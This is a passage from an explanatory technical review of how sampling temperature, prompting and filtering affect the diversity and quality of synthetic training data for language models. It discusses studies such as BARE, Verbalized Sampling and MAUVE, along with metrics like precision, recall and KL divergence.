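A lower S means a more diverse dataset. To measure quality, Zhu and colleagues introduced the indistinguishability rate. GPT-4o is given one generated example mixed with three real ones and has to pick the low-quality one. The rate is the share of trials in which it picks a real example, so random guessing would give 75%. Some datasets scored above 90%, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to oddities in real data, since a typical synthetic example can look better than an unusual real one. Typical text therefore scores higher, and the rate does not measure whether answers are correct.

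On school mathematics problems, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B produced examples with an average similarity of 0.313, compared with 0.421 for the instruction-tuned version, even though the base model ran at a lower temperature (0.7 rather than 1). When both models wrote posts for 20 online discussion groups, the base model covered 19 groups and the tuned model at most 14. The tuned model's examples usually looked more realistic. Editing the base model's mathematics problems raised their indistinguishability rate from 44% to 54% and left their similarity almost unchanged.

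Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

| Training data | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8% |
| Instruction-tuned model alone | 17.8% |
| Base model alone | 22.4% |
| BARE, edited by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 29.8% |
| BARE, edited by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

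The paper gets its headline improvement of 101% by comparing the last figure with 17.8%. An appendix gives 22.4% for the same instruction-tuned data, which would reduce the improvement to 60%.

Much of the gain comes from the editing. When an instruction-tuned Llama wrote the drafts, the student reached 25.4% with Llama as the editor and 30.8% with GPT-4o as the editor. Using a base model for the drafts instead added another 4 to 5 points, so variety does contribute, but less than the main comparison suggests.

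### BARE against three temperatures

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a better temperature would have been enough. They generated 1,000 examples with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at each of three temperatures and fine-tuned a separate copy of the same model on each set. The tasks were answering general questions from Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA), answering medical questions from research abstracts (PubMedQA), and predicting a program's output from a description (LiveCodeBench).

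| Training data | HotpotQA | PubMedQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 53% | 18.6% |
| Tuned model, T = 0.5 | 42% | 75% | 22.9% |
| Tuned model, T = 0.7 | 50% | 72% | 20.6% |
| Tuned model, T = 1 | 49% | 72% | 20.1% |
| BARE, 8B models | 58% | 73% | 28.1% |

BARE beat the tuned model at every temperature tested on HotpotQA and LiveCodeBench, but on PubMedQA the tuned model did better at T = 0.5. The two question-answering tests had 100 questions each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and BARE's 8-point lead on HotpotQA could be luck. LiveCodeBench had 442 questions, and BARE's 5.2-point lead there is about 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are independent, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

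On the two question-answering tasks, similarity hardly changed with temperature. It went from 0.220 to 0.214 on HotpotQA and stayed between 0.375 and 0.377 on PubMedQA. Each of these prompts contained retrieved passages, drawn from 100 different sets, so the seed material supplied most of the variety.

On LiveCodeBench, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 did make the data more diverse, with similarity falling from 0.450 to 0.365. But the indistinguishability rate also fell, from 53% to 33%, and the student got worse. BARE's data had a similarity of 0.462, so it was less diverse than the tuned model's data at any of the three temperatures. BARE's advantage on this task must therefore come from something other than diversity as the embeddings measure it.

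The sweep also stopped at T = 1, the highest setting at which Zhu and colleagues found the Llama models coherent. In La Rosa's tests, Llama-3.1-8B was one of the models that high temperatures damaged most, so a generator that tolerates them better might have gained more. With 70-billion-parameter models, BARE no longer beat the tuned model on HotpotQA (54% against 55%) or LiveCodeBench (25.6% against 26.0%).

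### Asking for variety in the prompt

A developer limited to a commercial assistant has no base model to sample from but can still change the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tried several prompting methods with GPT-4o. Telling it to write as a different persona each time lowered the similarity of mathematics problems from 0.427 to 0.308, about the level of the base model. They attributed the drop to changes in the story around each problem rather than in the mathematics, so prompts can vary the surface of a text just as temperature does. For emails, personas made almost no difference (0.580 against 0.574), but asking for several emails in one response lowered similarity to 0.363. Student models trained on data from these prompts did not consistently beat those trained on ordinary samples.

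Verbalized Sampling asks the assistant for several responses, such as five, and an estimated probability for each. The idea is that a peaked model gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but gives a varied set when asked for a distribution, because a varied set is the most typical answer to that request. In a test on poems, a 70-billion-parameter base model had a diversity of 45.4%. Under ordinary prompting, this fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30%.

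Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect on student models. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, and had a Qwen model write the solutions. They then trained three small Qwen models on each set and averaged their accuracy over three mathematics tests.

| Prompt for the questions | Average student accuracy |
|---|---|
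| No training | 32.8% |
| One question at a time | 30.6% |
| Five questions at once | 34.3% |
| Five questions with probabilities | 36.1% |
| The same, over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on questions written one at a time left the students worse than no training did. Simply asking for five questions at once accounts for more than half of the 6.9-point gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts some doubt on whether the probabilities matter. On simple questions with many right answers, plainly asking GPT-4o for all of them covered 92.8% of the answers in its first 100 attempts, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

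*Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) also supports the simpler approach of asking for several examples in one prompt. This made the examples 22 to 28% less similar in meaning and raised the F1 score of text classifiers, which combines precision and recall, by 6 to 43.8 points.

None of this shows that a better prompt beats a better temperature. Zhang and colleagues varied temperature only for poems, and their student results compare only prompts. Zhu and colleagues tested personas against GPT-4o at one fixed temperature per task. The students trained on one question at a time may have done badly partly because nobody had tuned the temperature for that prompt.

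### Changing the generator or the seed material

Replacing one assistant with another may not add much diversity. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared responses from several models with human ones. The models had almost the same semantic diversity, 0.951 on average, and all were below the human figure of 0.971. Whether a model has had instruction tuning seems to matter more, although a base model needs examples to imitate and makes more mistakes.

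The more common solution is to vary the seed material. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, found that many methods get their diversity simply by starting from a large seed dataset. A developer who has thousands of real customer complaints can put a different one in each prompt and sample at a low temperature. This approach is little help to developers who want synthetic data because they have few real examples.

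### Using both

Supporters of more randomness can reply that temperature and prompting can be used together. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on poems at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Verbalized Sampling gave a better balance of diversity and quality than the other prompts across this range, and combining it with a suitable temperature improved the balance further.

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses temperature to vary the ideas in a text. The model first writes a short statement of what the text will say, then the full text. For comments on news stories, a higher temperature in the first step gave more coherent text at the same level of diversity. This suggests that the objection applies less to temperature itself than to using one setting for every token.

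Developers can also change the sampler in other ways, such as logit suppression or the projection method in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, which raises entropy while keeping the text more realistic than raising the temperature does. For an assistant model with a peaked output distribution, it makes sense to vary the prompt or seed material before tuning the temperature, since the best temperature for a repetitive prompt may be too high for a varied one.

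The three cases differ on whether raising the temperature moves generated text closer to real text or further from it, how much errors matter, and how much variety helps. Errors matter less if a developer can filter them out easily or if the student model can learn from partly wrong examples. The value of variety depends on what the student already knows, how many examples it gets, and whether later models will train on its output.

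## Does a higher temperature bring generated text closer to real text?

When a generator's choices are narrower than those of human writers, raising the temperature brings its text closer to real text, up to a point. Beyond that, further increases mostly add unlikely tokens, and the text becomes less like real text again.

### Heating a single choice

Suppose a sentence in real text can continue with one of four tokens, A, B, C or D, and a generator gives A too much probability and C far too little.

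| Token | Real text | Generator, T = 1 | T = 1.55 | T = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.11 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 1.29 |
| KL divergence from real to generated (nats) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

At a temperature of about 1.55, the generator's entropy equals that of real text, and the KL divergence falls from 0.42 to 0.23 nats. No temperature can reduce the divergence to zero, because the generator ranks B above C, while in real text C is four times as likely as B, and changing the temperature never changes a ranking. Raising it also moves B further from its real probability. The divergence is lowest at a higher temperature, about 2.8, where the output is more random than real text.

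If the generator has too little entropy at a single choice, raising the temperature until its entropy matches that of real text always reduces this divergence. The distributions with at least as much entropy as real text form a convex set, which includes the real distribution. Mattei and Loureiro discuss a result showing that the tempered distribution is the member of this set closest to the generator's original distribution. Because the set is convex, moving to its closest member also brings the generator closer to every other member, including the real distribution.

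A text contains many choices, though, and the same temperature applies to all of them. Suppose half of them are like the one above and half are like the earlier tail example, where the generator gives the expected token a probability of 0.995 and spreads the rest over 50,000 others. Suppose also that real text always has the expected token at choices of the second kind.

| Temperature | Divergence, open choice | Divergence, near-certain choice | Average |
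|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.005 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1.55 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

The temperature that suits the open choice works much worse for the near-certain one. The best compromise is a temperature of about 1.15, which improves the average only from 0.21 to 0.19. If near-certain choices are more common than open ones, as they probably are in ordinary prose, the best temperature is closer to 1.

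### Loss on real text

A developer can compare temperatures by KL divergence even though nobody knows the true probabilities of real text. The temperature that gives the generator its lowest average loss on real text also gives the lowest divergence, because the two differ only by the entropy of real text, which is the same at every temperature.

This loss mainly measures coverage, because a model can only achieve a low loss by giving reasonable probability to everything in the real data. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses it to measure diversity for that reason. The loss penalizes noise much less. If a generator writes perfect reviews 90% of the time and gibberish otherwise, the divergence is only −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats for a whole review, but it is infinite if the generator never writes about billing errors and real reviewers do.

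Computing the loss also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. And because each token is scored after a stretch of human text, the loss does not capture the errors that build up when the model continues its own output.

### Precision and recall for text

Precision is the share of generated texts that are near a real one, and recall is the share of real texts that are near a generated one. Both work much as they do for images, with a text embedding model in place of the image network.

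Precision and recall both depend on which features of a text the embedding model captures, and neither measures whether a label is correct. Noise can also raise recall. In the usual version, the neighborhood around each generated text extends to its k-th nearest generated neighbor. Scattered, incoherent texts have distant neighbors, so their neighborhoods are large and may include real texts that they do not resemble.

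Counting what falls in range has a further problem when the question is about temperature. The softmax gives every token some probability, so in principle a language model can produce any text at any temperature, and its range never changes. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, therefore use a version that compares probabilities. If P is the real distribution and Q the generated one, then

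precision_λ = Σ_x min(λP(x), Q(x))

recall_λ = Σ_x min(P(x), Q(x)/λ)

A large λ makes the first sum sensitive to text that the generator produces but people don't write, and a small λ makes the second sum sensitive to real text that the generator almost never produces.

They proved that at temperature T, precision is at most

(share of all possible token strings that occur in real text) × e^(ZL/T)

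where L is the length of the text and Z is the largest gap between any two of the model's logits. Recall has the same limit divided by λ. Real text is a tiny share of all possible strings, and only the exponential makes up for that. As T rises, the exponential shrinks towards 1. For the near-certain choice above, with one sensible token among 50,001, the limit is above 1 at T = 1 and so rules nothing out. At T = 2 it is 6.3%, and the actual chance of the sensible token is 5.9%.

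Verine and colleagues also analyzed a simplified case in which real text is equally likely to use any of a small set of tokens at each position. The model matches real text except at two positions. At one, it gives some of the right tokens too little probability, and at the other, it gives wrong tokens a little probability. Precision falls as the temperature rises. Recall typically rises at first, because the underweighted tokens gain probability, but eventually falls below its level at T = 1, because the wrong tokens gain too much. They propose training the model with a loss that favors coverage, then lowering the temperature if precision matters more.

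### MAUVE

MAUVE is a widely used single score for how close a set of generated texts is to a set of real ones. As *SynthTextEval* (2025) sets out, the software turns every text into an embedding, groups the embeddings into clusters, and counts how often real and generated texts fall into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P for real text and Q for generated text. It then mixes them in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and for each mixture plots the point

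( e^(−c·KL(Q‖R)), e^(−c·KL(P‖R)) )

where c is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 when the histograms are identical and close to 0 when they do not overlap. Nonsense and missing variety both lower the score, so a low MAUVE does not reveal which of them is to blame.

The score also depends heavily on how researchers compute it. *SOL* (2026) shows that it changes with the number of texts and clusters, and was still changing at 5,000 texts with the standard number of clusters. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) shows that weaker embedding models can inflate the score, and lists five popular models that by default read only the first 75 to 256 tokens of a text. High-temperature text often goes wrong late, in a part these models would not read. *SOL* found that embeddings taken from the last position of a language model instead missed random tokens at the start of a text.

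Text length can also dominate the MAUVE score. *GEMCo* (2026) compared two random halves of the same set of real counselling messages and got a MAUVE of 0.94, but comparing the shorter half with the longer half gave 0.06. Temperature can change text length, so part of any change in MAUVE across temperatures may come from length. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends first scoring two separate samples of real text against each other to find a practical ceiling. It then recommends using the same sample size for generated text and repeating the calculation with different samples.

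### Likelihood under another model

An independent language model can score generated text by how well it predicts each token. Gibberish is hard to predict, so this score catches many of the failures that high temperatures cause. But a generator can also get an excellent score by repeating itself. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) warns that collapsing the entropy of the output artificially improves the score.

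People write surprising things, so real text isn't as predictable as it could be. If an outside model's loss on generated text is lower than its loss on real text, that is a sign of distribution shift, just as a higher loss is. The sensible target is the outside model's loss on real text.

### Why diversity alone is not enough

Entropy and distance between examples are measured without comparing the generated text to real text, so they cannot distinguish better coverage of real text from noise. Adding ten strings of random words to a set of reviews may raise the average distance more than adding ten reviews about billing errors, because the random strings resemble nothing else in the set.

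Researchers therefore often measure both quality and diversity at several temperatures and plot the results as a curve. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) introduced this practice to compare text generators that balanced quality and diversity differently at their default settings.

### Matching the diversity of the training data

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, by Youqi Wu and Farzan Farnia, compares models' output with their training data. This is possible only when that data is public, as it is for models such as OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. Wu and Farnia took short openings from the data, usually three tokens long, and compared the next two tokens in the original with two tokens generated by the model.

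A corpus rarely contains the same opening many times, so they could not measure entropy separately for each one. They measured it over all the pairs of openings and continuations at once. For every two pairs, they multiplied the similarity of the openings by the similarity of the continuations. They put the results in a matrix K_XY, divided it by the number of pairs n, and computed its entropy from its eigenvalues, which sum to 1. They then subtracted the entropy of the matrix for the openings alone, K_X:

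H(continuation | opening) = H(K_XY / n) − H(K_X / n), with H(A) = −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of A. The exponential of this number is roughly how many distinguishable continuations there are. With 20,000 pairs and models of about a billion parameters, the results were:

| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
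| Sampling from the full distribution | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

Every decoding method produced less varied text than the training data, even though these are base models. A simple count of country mentions showed the same pattern. In OLMo's training text, the mentions were as varied as if 54 countries were equally common. The equivalent number was 42 for text sampled from the full distribution and 27 for greedy text, where the UK and the United States made up about 40% of mentions.

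The gap was smaller when the model was given a longer opening. OLMo's sampled text scored 6% below its training data with an 8-token opening and a 64-token continuation, but 1.5% below with a 32-token opening and a 16-token continuation. Prompts for synthetic data are usually longer than three tokens, so a base model prompted with real examples may need less correction than the main results suggest.

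Wu and Farnia then raised OLMo's temperature to about 1.9, where the conditional entropy matched that of the training data. They compared the result with a method they call entropy projection, which gives a weight to each of ten continuations of each opening. The weights for one opening always add up to the same total, and the method searches for the smallest change from equal weights that raises the conditional entropy. It generates no new text and does not retrain the model.

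| Text | Precision | Loss under an independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.000 | 4.679 |
| T ≈ 1.9 | 0.930 | 4.938 |
| Entropy projection | 0.979 | 3.713 |

The text generated at a higher temperature had the right amount of variety but was less realistic than the training data by both measures. About 7% of it fell outside the range of the training continuations, compared with about 2% for the projection. The guarantee for a single next-token choice does not apply here, because Wu and Farnia matched the entropy of embeddings over more than one token, not the entropy of each choice.

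The projection's lower loss, which they treat as a second advantage over heating, is better evidence that the projected text is easy to predict than that it is realistic. Its loss is 0.97 below that of the training data, while the heated text's loss is only 0.26 above. They also give no figures for ordinary sampling at T = 1 in this comparison. Since the projection only reweights text the model has already generated, much of its high precision may come from that text and not from the reweighting.

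Unlike temperature, the projection can change the ranking of candidates. Wu and Farnia sampled 1,000 completions of a sentence about a vibrant city in "Northern America". The projection cut Toronto's share from 20.6% to 17.7% and Vancouver's from 19.8% to 13.7%. It raised Miami's from 1.8% to 4.6% and Denver's from 2.0% to 3.5%, so Miami overtook Denver. C would have to overtake B in the same way in the four-token example. But the method does not use information about which cities real text mentions most. It favors candidates that add variety, which are not always the ones the generator underestimates.

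### Movie reviews at higher temperatures

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EPSVEC*, generated synthetic versions of private text collections, including IMDb movie reviews. They used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two synthetic example reviews in the prompt. To steer the generated text towards the real reviews, they computed the average difference between the model's internal activations on real and synthetic reviews, added random noise to protect privacy, and added the result to the activations during generation.

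As Banayeeanzade and colleagues raised the temperature, the generated reviews first became more like the real ones and then less like them. The reviews were repetitive and less varied in wording and style than real ones at low temperatures, while at high temperatures the model wrote text unlike anything in the collection. Verine and colleagues derived the same pattern for recall. Banayeeanzade and colleagues plot the curve but don't give the best temperature. Their main experiments used a temperature of 1.6, with 2,000 reviews per dataset. The generated IMDb reviews scored 72.3 out of 100 on MAUVE, compared with 89.3 for real reviews.

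A temperature of 1.6 is surprisingly high for a model that La Rosa found fragile in its instruction-tuned form. It probably helped that a second language model discarded low-quality reviews. The main runs also kept the default sampling settings, whereas two competing methods switch off top-k and top-p. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that with those methods, the same base model produced gibberish above T = 1. The prompt may also matter, because all reviews with the same label started from the same two examples. This may reduce the variety of the output and leave more of that problem for a high temperature to correct.

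The choice of generator mattered much more than any plausible change in temperature. The instruction-tuned version of Llama, at the same temperature of 1.6, had a MAUVE score of only 8.4 on IMDb. Its reviews repeated the same openings and were so plainly positive or negative that a classifier trained on real reviews labeled them almost perfectly, though it made more mistakes on real ones. Even so, a language model used as a judge rated reviews from the instruction-tuned model higher in quality than real reviews.

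A BERT classifier trained on the base model's more realistic reviews scored 84.3% on real reviews, while one trained on the instruction-tuned model's reviews scored 86.9%. For classifying reviews as positive or negative, the instruction-tuned model's clear labels apparently made up for a large distribution shift. The base model's reviews are still the better choice for a developer who wants synthetic reviews that represent real customers.

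### Conversations for testing agents

In *SynAE*, Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) measured how close synthetic data was to real data, but the data was meant for testing models rather than training them. Their real dataset held 225 conversations in which an assistant uses software tools to recommend tourist attractions. They generated synthetic versions with NVIDIA's NeMo tool, using three instruction-tuned models and five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9.

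They computed precision and recall on the assistant's final answers. They also ran three AI agents on the real and synthetic tasks and averaged the absolute differences in success rate. In the table, this "difficulty gap" is 0 when each agent does equally well on both.

| Temperature | Mistral 24B: precision | Recall | Difficulty gap | Nemotron 9B: precision | Recall | Difficulty gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
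| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

For two of the three generators, a higher temperature lowered precision and raised recall overall, though not at every step. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear trend. Nemotron had a recall of 90% but a precision of 3%, which suggests that a few generated answers counted as neighbors of nearly all the real ones. Recall may therefore overstate the coverage.

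Answers could be valid even when precision was low. A language model judged 80% of Mistral's answers valid at T = 0.1 and 89% at T = 0.9, although only 1% of the answers at T = 0.9 resembled the real ones. This looks like distribution shift with little added noise, because the answers completed the task but differed from those in the real dataset. A filter that checked only correctness would have kept most of them.

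Such a shift can change agents' success rates. On the real tasks, the three agents succeeded 100%, 64% and 96% of the time. On Nemotron's tasks, they succeeded 100%, 56% and 64% of the time at T = 0.1, and 100%, 32% and 30% at T = 0.5. The higher temperature made the tasks much harder than the real ones for the two weaker agents and reversed their order. Mistral's tasks, however, matched the real results best at T = 0.5, with a gap of only 0.01. The best temperature differed between the two generators, and neither precision nor recall would have predicted it.

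### When heating helps

Whether a higher temperature helps also depends on the length of the text. Cao and colleagues had base models with up to 72 billion parameters continue 128 tokens of human writing, and tracked the models' next-token entropy for up to 1,024 tokens. If a model is well calibrated, this entropy equals its loss on human text. The loss stayed level or fell slightly through the human texts, while the entropy of the models' own output kept rising. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had found the same rise in entropy in GPT-2.

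A model's loss on human text is never lower than the text's true entropy, so these long outputs were already more random than human writing at T = 1. Larger models were hardly better on encyclopedia articles and stories, where the fitted trend shows only about 11% less of this error in a model ten times as large. For code, the same increase in size cuts the error by about half.

This seems to contradict Wu and Farnia, who found base models less varied than their training data, but they used much shorter texts and measured variety of meaning, not the randomness of each token. A long text can drift into odd wording, which raises next-token entropy, without covering more subjects. Raising a base model's temperature throughout a long text would add to the drift. Raising it only for the opening, where the subject is still undecided, and lowering it for the rest fits both findings better, though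 neither study tested this.

Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy, and that the largest tuned models end up with too little. Raising the temperature can then undo some of the shift, but it cannot restore ideas that the model ranks wrongly or almost never produces. In D'Ecclesiis and colleagues' simulated survey, moving the temperature between 0.2 and 1 changed the spread of the answers only modestly, so any mismatch with real respondents would have remained.

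Raising the temperature is therefore most likely to reduce distribution shift when the generator's output is less varied than the real text, the increase is moderate, and either the texts are short or the sampler truncates the tail of unlikely tokens. It is likely to increase the shift when a base model already matches the real data, when the text is long and truncation is off, or when most choices have one sensible answer. A developer with a few hundred real examples can check which case applies by generating equally large sets at several temperatures and comparing each with the real examples on precision and recall. A rise in recall with little loss of precision suggests that the generated text has moved closer to real text, which a rise in diversity alone does not show.

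## Can errors be filtered out after sampling?

A developer can sample at a high temperature and remove the resulting errors afterwards by drawing many answers to each question and keeping those that pass a check. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the common version, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the developer samples several solutions to a problem, discards those with a wrong final answer and trains the student on the rest. Developers can check programs with tests and mathematics with reference answers. Where neither exists, a language model can act as judge.

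With a perfect check, wrong samples would waste computing time but would not harm the student. The best temperature would then be the one that produces useful correct samples with the least computation.

### The cost of a distinct correct answer

Suppose a mathematics problem has four correct methods, and the generator's correct solutions use them with the probabilities from the earlier four-token example: 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.91, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.001 at T = 0.5. Suppose also that 90% of solutions pass the check at T = 0.5 but only 45% at T = 1. If a is the pass rate and s_i the share of method i, then k tries find on average

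Σ_i [1 − (1 − a s_i)^k]

different correct methods. The results for the two temperatures are:

| Tries | Methods found, T = 0.5 | Methods found, T = 1 | Tries per method, T = 0.5 | Tries per method, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.27 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.35 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| 64 | 2.53 | 3.34 | 25 | 19 |

At T = 1, a correct solution always takes twice as many tries on average as at the lower temperature, but a new method takes fewer once the total exceeds about four tries. Raising the temperature makes a method easier to find if its share of correct solutions grows by a larger factor than the pass rate shrinks. If only 10% of solutions passed at T = 1, 16 tries would find an average of 1.1 methods, or one per 14 tries.

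In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled solutions to competition problems from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.8 and recorded how quickly they had a correct solution for a given share of the problems. Higher temperatures were faster, but settings from 1.0 upwards differed little, and from 1.7 the output was nonsense. They chose a temperature of 1.6, with a top-p of 0.95.

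The best temperature also differs between questions. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what people believe, usually drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the chance of a correct answer had a single peak. If greedy decoding solved the question, the peak was at temperature zero. Otherwise, the chance rose from zero to a peak at some positive temperature, then fell.

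Orly and colleagues found that the best single temperature depends on how many times the developer can try each question. The choice of temperature mainly affects questions that need roughly that many tries, because much easier questions get solved at almost any sensible temperature and much harder ones at none. An optimal mix of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of tries, but tuning one temperature to the number of tries recovered most of that gain. The researchers counted a question as solved after one correct answer, so their results do not measure how many different correct answers a temperature yields.

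Real generators may find new methods more slowly than the example suggests. In *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning* (2024), the number of programs with different meanings rose with temperature but levelled off beyond about 1.33, possibly because the higher settings also used top-p. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, correct programs sampled at a high temperature still had similar structures.

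### CoT-Factory: writing the missing reasoning

Records of AI agents at work often contain the actions but not the reasoning behind them, because companies hide their models' reasoning. In *CoT-Factory*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the missing reasoning. At each step, the model is given the record so far and the next action, and writes reasoning that leads to that action.

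A larger Qwen model then checks whether the reasoning could lead to the action, extracts every problem and plan in the reasoning, and compares them with the record. The first version to pass within eight tries goes into the training data. If none passes, the student trains on the action alone.

Zhu and colleagues generated reasoning at five temperatures, trained a student model on each set, and tested the students on agent tasks in a computer terminal.

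| Temperature | Passed within eight tries | Student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.3% | 18.7% |
| 0.3 | 99.5% | 31.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 32.7% |
| 0.7 | 99.2% | 36.7% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 38.0% |

Greedy decoding gives the same text every time, so eight tries are no better than one. It also did worse on the first try than sampling at T = 1, where about 89% of steps passed. The usual assumption that fewer samples pass at a higher temperature did not hold here.

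Nearly every step had accepted reasoning from T = 0.3 upwards, yet the student's score rose by another 6.67 points over that range. Zhu and colleagues attribute this gain to the wider range of valid explanations sampled at higher temperatures. That is plausible, but they did not measure variety in their temperature comparison.

The test was also small, with 50 tasks and three attempts at each, so the 6.67-point gain is 10 attempts out of 150. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points, so the gain could be chance, although the score did rise at every step. The jump of 19 attempts between T = 0 and T = 0.3 is harder to dismiss, but the student at T = 0 also had no reasoning for a third of the steps.

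Zhu and colleagues did not try temperatures above 1, so their experiment does not support using them either. Their sampler also used guidance at a scale of 2, with the same formula as in image generators, to tie the reasoning more closely to the action. At T = 1, it was therefore not sampling from the model's ordinary distribution.

The design of the check seems to have mattered about as much as the temperature. In a comparison without guidance, the student scored 31.3% with no quality check, 30.6% when a model judged each piece of reasoning as a whole, and 37.3% with the more detailed check. The model that judged whole pieces sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected the same text. These differences are also uncertain because they come from the same 150 attempts.

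### Self-Verified Distillation: a model that checks its own answers

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had a model generate answers, check them and train on those it accepted, without reference answers, tests or a stronger teacher. Each answer had to pass three checks:

- The model guesses the question from the answer alone, then compares its guess with the real question.
- It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
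- It judges whether the answer is complete and correct.

Lee and Liang repeated each check one, three or five times and required every verdict to be favorable. They sampled one, four or eight candidates per question and kept the first that passed. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on programming problems from two versions of LiveCodeBench, averaged over six runs.

| Training data | Version 5 | Version 6 |
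|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| Unfiltered answers | 43.0% | 36.4% |
| 1 candidate, checks run once | 46.4% | 39.4% |
| 1 candidate, checks run five times | 48.9% | 41.6% |
| 4 candidates, checks run once | 44.8% | 35.2% |
| 4 candidates, checks run five times | 47.4% | 39.7% |
| 8 candidates, checks run once | 46.2% | 39.2% |
| 8 candidates, checks run five times | 49.0% | 41.9% |

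Training on unfiltered answers lowered the model's scores on both versions, by only 2.1 and 1.1 points. Using four candidates with one round of checks did no better. Five rounds of checks beat one round for every number of candidates, but with strict checking, eight candidates were hardly better than one.

In mathematics, the number of candidates mattered more. With five rounds of checks, eight candidates per question raised scores on two competitions by 10.0 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.0 and 2.0 points for one candidate. Lee and Liang think this is because strict checks leave too little training data when each question has only one candidate. However, with eight candidates, the score on the 2026 AIME was 61.0% after either one or three rounds of checks and 69.3% after five. This uneven pattern suggests that luck played some part.

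A simpler check that only asked the model whether the answer was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points on these competitions, compared with 8.4 for the three-part check. Unfiltered answers also brought gains in mathematics and science, though smaller ones, so filtering was not always necessary.

All the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95, so the results support careful checking but do not show that it makes a high temperature worthwhile. Checking can also take many model calls. Five rounds take 20 calls per candidate, so generating and checking eight candidates takes up to 168 calls per question. When most samples fail, as they may at a high temperature, many of these calls are spent rejecting them.

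### Why a filter can need noise

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied filtering in a model simple enough for proofs. A linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each of d features by a coefficient and adding up the results. The true coefficients are β*, and the model has estimated them as β̂ from n real examples. To create a synthetic example, it takes features x, computes its prediction and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ:

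y = x·β̂ + noise

The noise plays the part of sampling temperature, a comparison that Sheen and Zhou draw themselves. The check accepts the example if y is within a tolerance δ of the true value:

|y − x·β*| ≤ δ

The model then estimates its coefficients again from the accepted examples.

Take a single feature with a true coefficient of 2, an estimate of 1.8 and a tolerance of 0.05. When the feature equals 1, the true value is 2 and the model predicts 1.8. The noise then has this effect:

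| Standard deviation of the noise | Share accepted | Average accepted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 1.964 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 1.998 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 2.000 |

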